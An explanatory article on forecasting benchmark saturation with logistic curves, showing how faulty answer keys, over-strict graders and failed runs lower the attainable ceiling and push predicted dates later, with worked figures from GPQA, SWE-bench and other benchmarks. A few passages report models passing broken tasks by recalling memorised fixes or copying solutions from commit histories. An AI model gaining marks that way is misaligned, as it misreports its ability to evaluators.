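# Grader ceilings in logistic forecasts of AI benchmark saturation

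## How a series of benchmark scores becomes a saturation date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, that researchers use to compare AI models. On a new benchmark, the best scores usually start low, climb, and then cluster near the top, at which point researchers call the benchmark saturated. To predict when that will happen, forecasters fit an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far and find the date when the curve passes some high score. They also have to assume or estimate the score at which the curve flattens.

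### From marked answers to a score

In the simplest case, a benchmark is a list of questions with a key of answers the benchmark's makers believe are correct. A script gives the model one point for each answer that matches the key. The score is the average, so 150 matches on 200 questions is 75%. Many tasks have no single short answer. For a programming task, the makers write tests and run the model's code against them. For an essay or a research plan, they write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain, and a person or a second language model uses it to grade the answer.

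All of these are graders, meaning that they decide whether an answer counts. A score is the share of answers that the grader accepted, which equals the share that the model got right only if the grader makes no mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample.

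### The frontier score

Forecasters throw most of the scores away. The frontier score on a given date is the best score that any model has achieved up to then, and only the results that raised it go into the fit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a table of dated results that includes OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table has several dozen entries for this benchmark between March 2023 and September 2025. Eleven of them set a record. (The last column comes into use further down.)

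| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds, ceiling at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1% | −4.6 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 3% | −3.5 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 5% | −2.9 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 7% | −2.6 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 10% | −2.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini (high) | 47% | −0.1 |
| December 2024 | o1 (medium) | 73% | 1.0 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 77% | 1.2 |
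| April 2025 | Grok-3 mini (high) | 78% | 1.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 (high) | 84% | 1.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 91% | 2.3 |

Forecasters discard these entries because they want to know what the best available system can do. A curve through all the entries would instead follow the mix of models that companies happen to release and the settings that evaluators happen to choose. DeepSeek-V3 came out nine days after o1 and scored 16%, compared with o1's 73%. The lower score reflects a different kind of model from another company, not a decline in AI's mathematical ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% in one row and 78% in another, where it was allowed a large amount of reasoning text before answering.

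The running best can never fall, so a lucky run, or a marking error in a model's favour, stays in the series until a better result replaces it. It also leaves few data points. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) built the same kind of series, which he calls the frontier envelope, for five well-known benchmarks and had seven to ten points for each.

### The logistic curve and its straight-line form

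The curve that forecasters usually fit is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y(t) is the frontier score at date t, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The midpoint t0 is the date when the curve reaches half of L and rises fastest. The slope k determines how quickly the curve rises. If time is measured in years, the curve takes about 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of L.

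Some rearranging turns the S into a straight line:

ln( y / (L − y) ) = k(t − t0)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from the ceiling L. With L at 100%, a score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and a score of 91% has log-odds of 2.3. If the logistic curve is the right shape and L is the right ceiling, the log-odds plotted against the date fall on a line with slope k that crosses zero at t0. Because the log-odds depend on L, a forecaster needs a value for L before fitting the line, and a different value changes the log-odds.

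To get a date, the forecaster picks a saturation threshold s and solves for the time at which the curve reaches it:

saturation date = t0 + (1/k) × ln( s / (L − s) )

An ordinary least-squares line through the eleven log-odds in the table has a slope of about 3.1 a year and crosses zero in early November 2024. With the ceiling at 100%, the curve then passes 90% in July 2025, 95% in October 2025 and 99% in May 2026. It never reaches 100%, because the logarithm goes to infinity as s approaches L, and a threshold above L has no date either. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast by Epoch AI. Such fits can be rough, and this one gives 29% for July 2024, when the record was 10%. The first models that reason at length before answering came out two months later, and the record jumped to 47%, a change too abrupt for a smooth curve to follow well.

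For its forecasts in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI kept only scores from models that were plausibly the best at the time of publication. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, since a model that guesses on a four-option test will get about 25% by chance. It then fitted a sigmoid against time with a 90% prediction interval, and warned that the true uncertainty is larger. Sigmoids can also be fitted against variables other than time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release date in one method and the logarithm of training compute in another.

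In a fixed-ceiling fit, the forecaster sets L in advance, as in the worked example. In a free-ceiling fit, the forecaster estimates L from the scores, along with k and t0.

### Why an S, and how good the reasons are

The plainest reason for the shape is that a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so steady growth has to bend at both ends. The other reason concerns the questions. Suppose that each question has a difficulty and that a model gets it right once its ability exceeds that difficulty. The score is then the share of questions that lie below the model's ability. If most questions are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard ones, that share rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. A narrow spread of difficulty makes the climb steep and a wide spread makes it gentle. (A benchmark made half of school exercises and half of research problems would give a curve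 with a shelf in the middle, and the argument would fail for it.)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a benchmark score as a sigmoid of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This formula doesn't include time. If we also assume that the capability of the best models grows by a constant amount g each year, the score is logistic in time, with k equal to α × g and the midpoint at the date when C reaches D. Ho and colleagues do find a roughly steady gain among frontier models, about 0.55 units a year on their scale. But when they searched for accelerations, they found a break around April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This change nearly doubles k in the middle of the series, so a single logistic curve, which has a constant k, can't capture it.

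The logistic shape is therefore an assumption. There is a decent argument for it, but the record scores seldom fit it clearly better than the alternatives. Krakauer compared a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that climbs fastest at about 37% of its ceiling and then levels off more gradually. He chose between them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better. The logistic curve scored best on two of the five benchmarks, but its lead over the Gompertz curve was too small to decide between them: 25.9 against 26.1 on MMLU (general knowledge) and 16.7 against 16.8 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The straight line scored best on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, though it cannot fit for long on a scale that stops at 100%. The Gompertz curve scored best on the programming test HumanEval.

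*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of 3,765 benchmarks, sorted the longer series of record scores by shape. In one group of 378 benchmarks, scores came close to their highest values very early and gained little afterwards, leaving hardly any S-curve to fit. Even a forecaster who is sure that scores follow an S-curve must choose a formula for it. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, 2021) lists four, which approach their ceilings at different rates.

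### Three meanings of "saturated"

Some forecasters call a benchmark saturated when the frontier score passes a fixed raw number, such as Krakauer's 90%. A fixed number is easy to apply and to check afterwards, but it doesn't account for the highest achievable score. A score of 90% leaves ten points to gain if 100% is possible, but only two if the limit is 92%.

A second meaning of saturation uses the attainable share, which is the score divided by the grader ceiling c. The ceiling is the highest score that a fully capable system could expect given the faults in the questions, the key and the grader. If c is 95%, a raw score of 88% is an attainable share of about 93%, so a benchmark can pass 90% in this sense before its raw score does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a similar measure for WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. It subtracts the guessing rate from the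 raw accuracy and divides the result by the difference between the maximum and the guessing rate. This was possible because the benchmark comes with values for both. Most benchmarks have no stated maximum, so it has to be estimated.

In the remaining sense, a benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the high-scoring models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term this way when it warns evaluators against such benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no agreed working definition in the field and proposed a similar one. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models' scores are near the ceiling and too close together to tell apart statistically. If the scores cluster at a lower level, they call it stagnation.

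Akhtar and colleagues measure how closely the top five scores bunch together with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, they found 29 with an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. The index tended to be higher for older benchmarks and lower for benchmarks with more questions.

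The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, the standard error of the gap is then about 4 points and the index is 0.78, which is high saturation. With the full 10,000, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. The ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable. It hardly changed when Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, whereas only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes.

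Independent estimates of the ceiling are rare, so they use the best observed score instead. The index therefore cannot distinguish a benchmark on which no higher score is possible from one on which all current models share a weakness. They acknowledge that the index can be high even when scores are low. A curve fitted to the frontier score can be used to date when that score reaches a given value, or a given share of the ceiling if the ceiling is known. It cannot be used to date when the index reaches a given value, because the index also depends on the gap between the best model and the fifth best.

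### What the dates are for

Epoch AI uses its extrapolations to tell decision-makers which scientific and engineering tasks it expects AI to be able to do by 2030. The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when an AI company will have a system that can do all the coding its best engineer does, faster and cheaper. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that one of the model's two methods starts with the forecast saturation date of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to get from there to such a system. An error in the saturation date therefore carries over into the final forecast. Evaluators use saturation dates to plan when they will need a harder test, because a saturated one is no longer informative.

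In a fixed-ceiling fit, the forecaster commonly sets L, the curve's upper limit, to a perfect score. Wrong answer keys, over-strict graders and failed runs can lower the grader ceiling to, say, 93%, so the fitted curve approaches a score that no model can reach, however capable. The remaining questions are how far and in which direction this shifts the predicted date, and whether the forecaster could detect the problem from the scores.

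## Why a perfect score can be out of reach

A model that could solve every problem on a benchmark would still lose marks if some answers in the key were wrong, or if the connection dropped before the model replied. The size of the loss depends on how many items are faulty and how the grader scores good answers to them.

### The grader ceiling as a formula

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's items is faulty. A fully capable system gets all the sound items right, which earns it 1 − e. On a faulty item, the grader marks it right with probability g, which adds e × g. The grader ceiling is therefore

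c = 1 − e + e·g

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items are faulty. If the grader always rejects a capable system's answers to those items, g is 0 and the ceiling is 90%. If it accepts half of them, g is 0.5 and the ceiling is 95%. A benchmark with only 5% faulty items and a g of 0 also has a ceiling of 95%. Someone who knows only that 10% of the items are faulty can't narrow the ceiling beyond the range of 90% to 100%.

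The value of g depends on the kind of fault. If the key to a four-option question gives B when the right answer is C, a capable system picks C and loses the mark every time, so g is 0. If none of the options is right, the system has to guess, and g is about a quarter. If the question has two reasonable readings and the key accepts only one, g is about a half. If the fault is a misprint that any expert would recognize, a capable system can still give the expected answer, so g is close to 1. For a whole benchmark, g is the average over its faulty items.

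The ceiling also depends on the system. A model trained on the answer key can match its wrong entries as easily as its right ones, and can then score higher than a better model that works out the answers itself. This makes it risky to infer the ceiling from the top scores.

Few benchmark makers estimate the ceiling. One exception is *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech for detecting when a speaker has finished. Each test label draws on two sources of evidence. A check found that 99.3% of labels were correct where the sources agreed (62.3% of the test set) and 93.5% where they disagreed, for a weighted average of 97.1%. If a label records only whether the speaker has finished, a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong, so g is 0 and the noise ceiling is 97.1%. The check covered 197 clips and relied on one listener, three of whose verdicts turned out to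 be wrong, so this ceiling is only an estimate, even though the task is a simple judgement about an eight-second clip.

### GPQA and its expert checks

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts to be hard for non-experts. Two other experts in the same field answered each question. These validators matched the answer key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions could be faulty by that measure. But in a quarter of the mismatches, the validator later described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74% (65 plus a quarter of 35).

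Both figures describe the full collection, but most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Diamond includes a question only if both validators matched the answer key, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. This agreement doesn't prove that a question is sound, because a validator can reach the key's answer for a bad reason. The makers could therefore say only that between 74% and 100% of the questions were sound. They guessed, without measuring it, that the share was near the top of that range.

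In a rough calculation, the ceiling depends on how often validators matched faulty answer keys. Suppose that a quarter of the collected questions were faulty, and that validators matched a faulty key 25% of the time, as if guessing among four options. To produce the observed agreement, they would have had to match about 80% of the sound keys. About 3% of the questions on which both validators matched the key would then be faulty, and a capable system that matched faulty keys as often as the validators did would score about 98%. If validators instead often shared the question writer's misconception and matched a faulty key half the time, about 15% of the surviving questions would be faulty, and such a system would score about 93%. Both estimates leave out the questions that got in after an admitted slip. Shared misconceptions let more faulty questions through, but they also make the keys to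 those questions easier to match.

The best models now score above much of the 74–100% range. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independently run results, lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, about seven questions short of perfect, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent leaderboard, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on GPQA Diamond because it considers the benchmark saturated.

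We can learn about c from such scores, but much less about e. If a model scores 96%, luck aside, the loss e × (1 − g) can't be more than about 4% for that model. The loss would be 4% if 4% of the questions were faulty and g were 0, but also if 10% were faulty and the grader accepted the model's answer to six in ten of them.

GPQA's makers concluded that once models pass the rate at which experts agree, further gains increasingly reflect skill at predicting what the question writers got wrong. A question can contain a mistake and still have an answer that experts agree on. For example, critics pointed to a quantum computing question that described a mathematical object incorrectly and had a wrong coefficient in its answer. One validator, who admitted to a careless mistake on it, still accepted the intended answer and remarked that a solver could have found it by elimination. After the release,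 a physicist told the makers that the intended option was recognisably the right one despite the error. Other mistakes are predictable because they follow from common misconceptions. The makers thought predicting mistakes was a useful skill, though it isn't the knowledge of science that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Audits of individual questions would settle how many are faulty, but the recent evidence is thin. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary, reports that an unnamed researcher found up to 12% of questions broken across GPQA and two other benchmarks, and that top models scored about 98% on the cleaned sets. The 98% figure fits a small number of bad questions. The summary also attributes an apparent limit of 92–93% on GPQA Diamond to broken questions, but that limit has not held, since Artificial Analysis measured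 GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If 7.5% of the questions are broken, GPT-6 Astra must be getting marks on at least half of them, so g can't be 0.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong. This rule makes the benchmark hard but also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The rule discards that 80% but keeps nearly all the questions with a wrong key, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Out of 100 submissions, about 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers were supposed to catch such cases, but their instructions did not require them to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take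 more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used its own tools and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Chemists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and predictions suggest that it is a solid and perhaps not noble.

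The benchmark's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They said the figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which a single reviewer objected, which they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They added that experts often disagree on hard medical questions. This is a fair caution against reading the figure as an error rate, since a disputed answer may still be right. But genuine disputes can still lower the ceiling, because a capable system may agree with the dissenting experts and lose the mark.

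Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own reviewers. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 undecided. Many repairs changed only the written explanation, which is not used in grading, so those errors could not have lowered a model's score. One wrong answer concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the drafts should be accepted if both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 100%, on the grounds that different computing routines on the chip produce slightly different numbers, but the theoretical rate is exactly 100%.

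The most useful numbers for estimating g come from questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer. Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on these questions before the repairs and between 43% and 52% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 20% to 50%. If its original marks came from questions it could solve, it got credit for about 40% of its correct answers on the flawed versions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 8% to 47%, the same calculation gives 17%.

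These figures allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. For most of the models, the gain on the whole text-only benchmark was about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions, which suggests that about 26% of the text questions had a repaired problem or answer. If e is 26% and g is between 0.17 and 0.40, the ceiling is between 78% and 84%, ignoring any errors among the undecided questions. The true ceiling could be higher, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair the faulty questions. They may have been more likely to change an answer key when models disagreed with it, which would make the jump on the repaired questions unusually large.

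### Finding faulty questions from the answers

Having experts review thousands of questions is expensive, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to choose which questions they review. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It assumes that a model's total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability, as people implicitly do when they rank models by their average score.

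They also assume that a model's results on different questions are independent once its ability is known. From these two assumptions they derive a simple statistical model of the answers, in which the chance that an AI model gets a question right is a logistic function of its ability minus the question's difficulty. Stronger models are then more likely to get any given question right, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right and have higher total scores. A question that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong breaks this pattern and may well have a wrong answer key.

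Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions by calculating three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, using a form of correlation designed for yes/no outcomes; how strongly it varies with the other questions compared to what chance would produce; and its correlation with the total score. They tested these on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which an earlier team had identified 88 of 997 questions as invalid. For the same amount of checking, all three found more of the invalid questions than two simpler methods did, though none found them all. Experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% were faulty.

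That 84% is the search's success rate, not the share of the benchmark that is faulty. The method can also flag sound questions. If a benchmark tests two unrelated skills, a model may be good at one and bad at the other, and sound questions can then correlate negatively. Correlations also can't identify a faulty question that every model gets wrong, because the scores on it don't vary, even though a wrong answer key is one of the likelier reasons for such a result.

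In their summary for the Stanford AI Lab, Truong and colleagues describe a check of the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded by a widely used leaderboard. About 30 were invalid. Of those, 93.3% had grading problems, and the rest were split evenly between ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. A typical grading problem is a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". These problems affected some models much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest after. A model that happens to write plain numbers loses no points to such a grader, so two equally capable models can have different ceilings on the same benchmark.

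Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, come closer to measuring the ceiling itself. Their formula for the chance that a model matches the key on a question is

P = c_i + (d_i − c_i) × σ(a_i(θ − b_i))

Here σ is the standard logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The constant c_i is the lower limit set by guessing, and is different from the grader ceiling c. The upper limit d_i is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. It should be 1 for a sound question, and it corresponds to g for a faulty one. The average of d_i over all questions is the grader ceiling.

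In practice, d_i is hard to estimate well enough to use this way. A low value can mean that the key is wrong or that the question is too hard for even the best models tested. Land and Bikel instead used d_i to look for errors. They fitted the formula to each question twice, with d_i fixed at 1 and then at 0, and checked which fitted better. They ran this on the answers of 114 models to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. A language model, weighing the opinions of other strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys, but it could have missed errors that models share. GPQA Diamond was one of the seven benchmarks, but its questions are too hard to judge without specialists, so Land and Bikel treated its keys as correct when they scored their method.

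Land and Bikel also found a reward model, which is trained to score other models' answers, that agreed with the answer key on 78% of the questions that appeared to be mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Which of these happened can't be determined from the answers alone. In either case, errors in the answer key can raise one model's score while lowering another's.

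### Graders that are too strict or too lax

Even on a multiple-choice test, a program has to find the letter in the model's reply. Vals AI, for example, searches for a short list of phrases such as "answer is (C)". *The Metanym Game* (2026) tests how much this step matters on GPQA Diamond. Counting only explicit final statements of the answer changed the scores of three of twelve models on the same replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.5 points, GPT-4.1 mini lost 3.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.5. Even under the more generous rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8%, compared with the 95.45% that Vals AI recorded for its preview version. *The Metanym Game* counts void answers as wrong, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody has broken the gap down by cause.

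Software tasks leave far more room for grading errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes a set of tests it isn't shown. The developers who fixed the original problem wrote most of these tests to check their own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they raised. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. For example, the tests for one task, a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, imported a function called get_annotation. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used any other name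 failed.

The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI audited, which were the ones its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are bound to be more common in that group than in the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 of them, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the other 418 tasks are sound and no good solution ever passes the faulty ones, the ceiling is 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That would be about 97% of the ceiling, and progress would have been slowing because almost no attainable points remained.

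But models pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning cited a later release of the software that had introduced a parameter of that name. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty tasks, g is at least 0.38 for this model and its ceiling is at least 89.8%. The extra six points come from memorized project history. Every leading model that OpenAI tested also reproduced an original fix, or exact details of a task, from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

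It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher then made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

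With e at 30% and g at 0, the ceiling would be 70%, but the best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. The share is 28% using the researcher's count of broken tasks and 42% using the engineers'. Some broken tasks can therefore still be passed, depending on what is wrong with them.

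| Fault | What the tests do | g for a capable system | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | Reject correct code over details that the task never specified | Near 0, unless the system guesses or remembers the details | 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
| Task unclear | Check for requirements that the description leaves out | Low, unless the system can infer them | 18.8% of the same 138 tasks |
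| Task misleading | Check for something other than what the description asks for | Near 0 | OpenAI gives no figure |
| Tests too lax | Accept correct code, and incomplete code as well | Near 1 | 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro by the researcher's count, 9.4% by the engineers' |

Lax tests don't lower the ceiling, since a correct solution passes them. They raise the scores of weaker models by letting incomplete work pass. If we take the tasks with lax tests out of the broken group, the ceiling for SWE-bench Pro rises to about 77% using the researcher's count and 75% using the engineers', both still below 80.3%.

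Some of the remaining marks may come from good guesses, because a hidden requirement might follow the project's usual conventions and a model that reads the surrounding code carefully could guess it. Others probably come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes. How much guessing and copying each contributed to the 80.3% is unknown.

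The count of broken tasks may also be too high for estimating a ceiling. OpenAI's reviewers assessed whether each task was a fair test, but the ceiling depends on whether a good solution can pass. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who audited the whole set claims that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, a range that includes the top score, though it is only one person's count.

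### Failed runs

Sometimes the grader never receives a complete answer. Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send questions to a company's servers. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, some refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Some returned empty replies or cut them off early, and a few replies ran past a ten-minute limit. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For its public results, it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain, but it sometimes makes exceptions.

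Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents several evaluations in which technical failures could lower a model's score. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, some of which have been faulty, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 290 private problems of the easier tiers, 21 still failed after at least ten retries and were marked wrong, as were 10 of the 290 for Gemini 3 Pro. For Grok 4, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI was under pressure to publish scores soon after the model's release, so it sent those problems straight to the grader, which generally meant a zero.

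At the time, the failures made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%. If it would have solved the 21 lost problems at the same rate as the rest, the failures cost it less than one point. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% and lost about 1.4 points on the same assumption. But the cost grows with ability. A system that could solve every problem would lose a mark for every failed run, so a failure rate of 21 in 290 would hold it to 92.8%. If a share f of the runs fails and the evaluator marks them wrong, the ceiling becomes

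c = (1 − f) × (1 − e + e·g)

If 10% of items are faulty and g is 0.5, the ceiling is 95%. If 3% of runs also fail, it falls to about 92%. A forecaster would see hardly any sign of either problem in early scores.

A failed run, unlike a wrong answer key, is easy to fix. When Epoch AI later reran Gemini 2.5 Pro, the problem didn't recur, and Epoch AI removed the model from its list of exceptions. Evaluators can also leave failed questions out of the average. Epoch AI's settings for FrontierMath allow up to 2% of the problems to go unscored, and OpenAI left 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks out of its tests of o3 and o4-mini because it couldn't get them to run. Leaving questions out avoids the automatic zero, but it distorts the score if the missing questions are harder or easier than the rest.

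Failures affect forecasts more than their average rate suggests because they are concentrated among new models, which set most of the records that forecasters fit. Epoch AI found that hosting companies were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, a recent release, than the more established Qwen3.

An evaluator's limits can also put a perfect score out of reach. In November 2025, Epoch AI began letting models read and write ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, because newer models were increasingly reaching the old limit. A model that reaches the limit before it submits an answer gets no credit, even if it was on its way to a solution.

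### Sampling error

Scores also vary by chance. For a score p on n questions, the usual formula for the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Epoch AI reports standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points for its own runs of eight models. When it tried different prompts and settings on an open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

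Sampling error can push a score up or down, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 19,800 questions instead of 198, the standard error at 90% would be 0.2 points. A ceiling lowers a perfect system's average score, and adding more questions of the same quality doesn't change that. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, the system will average 95% on either 198 or 19,800 questions.

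Repeating the test reduces only one part of the error. A model may answer the same question differently from run to run, and evaluators average out this variation by running GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times. The formula also includes the variation that comes from choosing one set of questions rather than another, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it. The questions are fixed in a forecast about this particular benchmark, so the formula somewhat overstates the noise in an averaged score.

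Chance errors tend to raise a frontier score, because a running best keeps the lucky results and drops the unlucky ones. Suppose that ten models would each average 90% in the long run, and that each one's score has an independent error of 2.1 points. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average. In practice the boost is smaller, because the models all answer the same questions and their errors are partly shared. Still, a record a point or two above an estimated ceiling may be due to luck, so it is not enough to show that the estimate was wrong.

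## How the ceiling changes the predicted date

On an invented benchmark, the best score is 20% in year 0 and 40% in year 1. A logistic curve fitted to these two scores reaches 90% at about year 3.7 if its ceiling is 100%, and at about year 5.0 if its ceiling is 92%. These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts for any real test.

### From the curve to a date

The curve reaches the saturation threshold s at the date

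t0 + (1/k) × ln( s / (L − s) )

The ceiling L appears in the last term, but k and t0 depend on it too, because the forecaster calculates both from log-odds measured against L. With two scores a year apart, the slope is the difference between their log-odds:

k = ln( 0.4 / (L − 0.4) ) − ln( 0.2 / (L − 0.2) )

With L at 100%, the log-odds are −1.39 in year 0 and −0.41 in year 1, so k is 0.98 a year. A line that starts at −1.39 and climbs by 0.98 a year crosses zero after 1.41 years, which is the midpoint t0. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and the curve needs another 2.20/0.98 = 2.24 years to get there. The total is 3.65 years. The same steps with lower ceilings give these dates:

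| Ceiling L | Slope k (per year) | Midpoint t0 (years) | ln( s / (L − s) ) for s = 90% | Date for 90% (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.41 | 2.20 | 3.7 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.89 | 4.2 |
| 92% | 1.02 | 1.26 | 3.81 | 5.0 |
| 91% | 1.02 | 1.24 | 4.50 | 5.6 |
| 90.1% | 1.03 | 1.22 | 6.80 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.22 | infinite | never |

Lowering the ceiling raises the slope slightly, because a climb from 20% to 40% covers a larger share of the curve's height. It also moves the midpoint earlier. These two changes alone would make the 90% date earlier, but the logarithm grows enough to make the date later overall.

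Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI in 2030* that wrong labels may make a perfect score impossible on many benchmarks, and that nobody knows the highest plausible score on RE-Bench. It expects this to make little difference to its fits because most of the scores lie well below any such ceiling. The example supports that claim for the slope, since lowering L from 100% to 92% changes k by only 4%. But the forecaster also uses L to turn the fitted curve into a date, and the same change in L makes that date 1.3 years later.

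The delay comes from the last stretch of the climb. In the form that Sandberg uses, the logistic curve rises at a rate of

k × y × (1 − y/L)

so it slows down as the remaining distance to L shrinks. At a score of 89%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% is still gaining 9.6 points a year. The curve with a ceiling of 92% is gaining 3.0. The time needed to reach a given score is the sum of many small steps, each divided by the speed at that point, and this sum becomes infinite at L.

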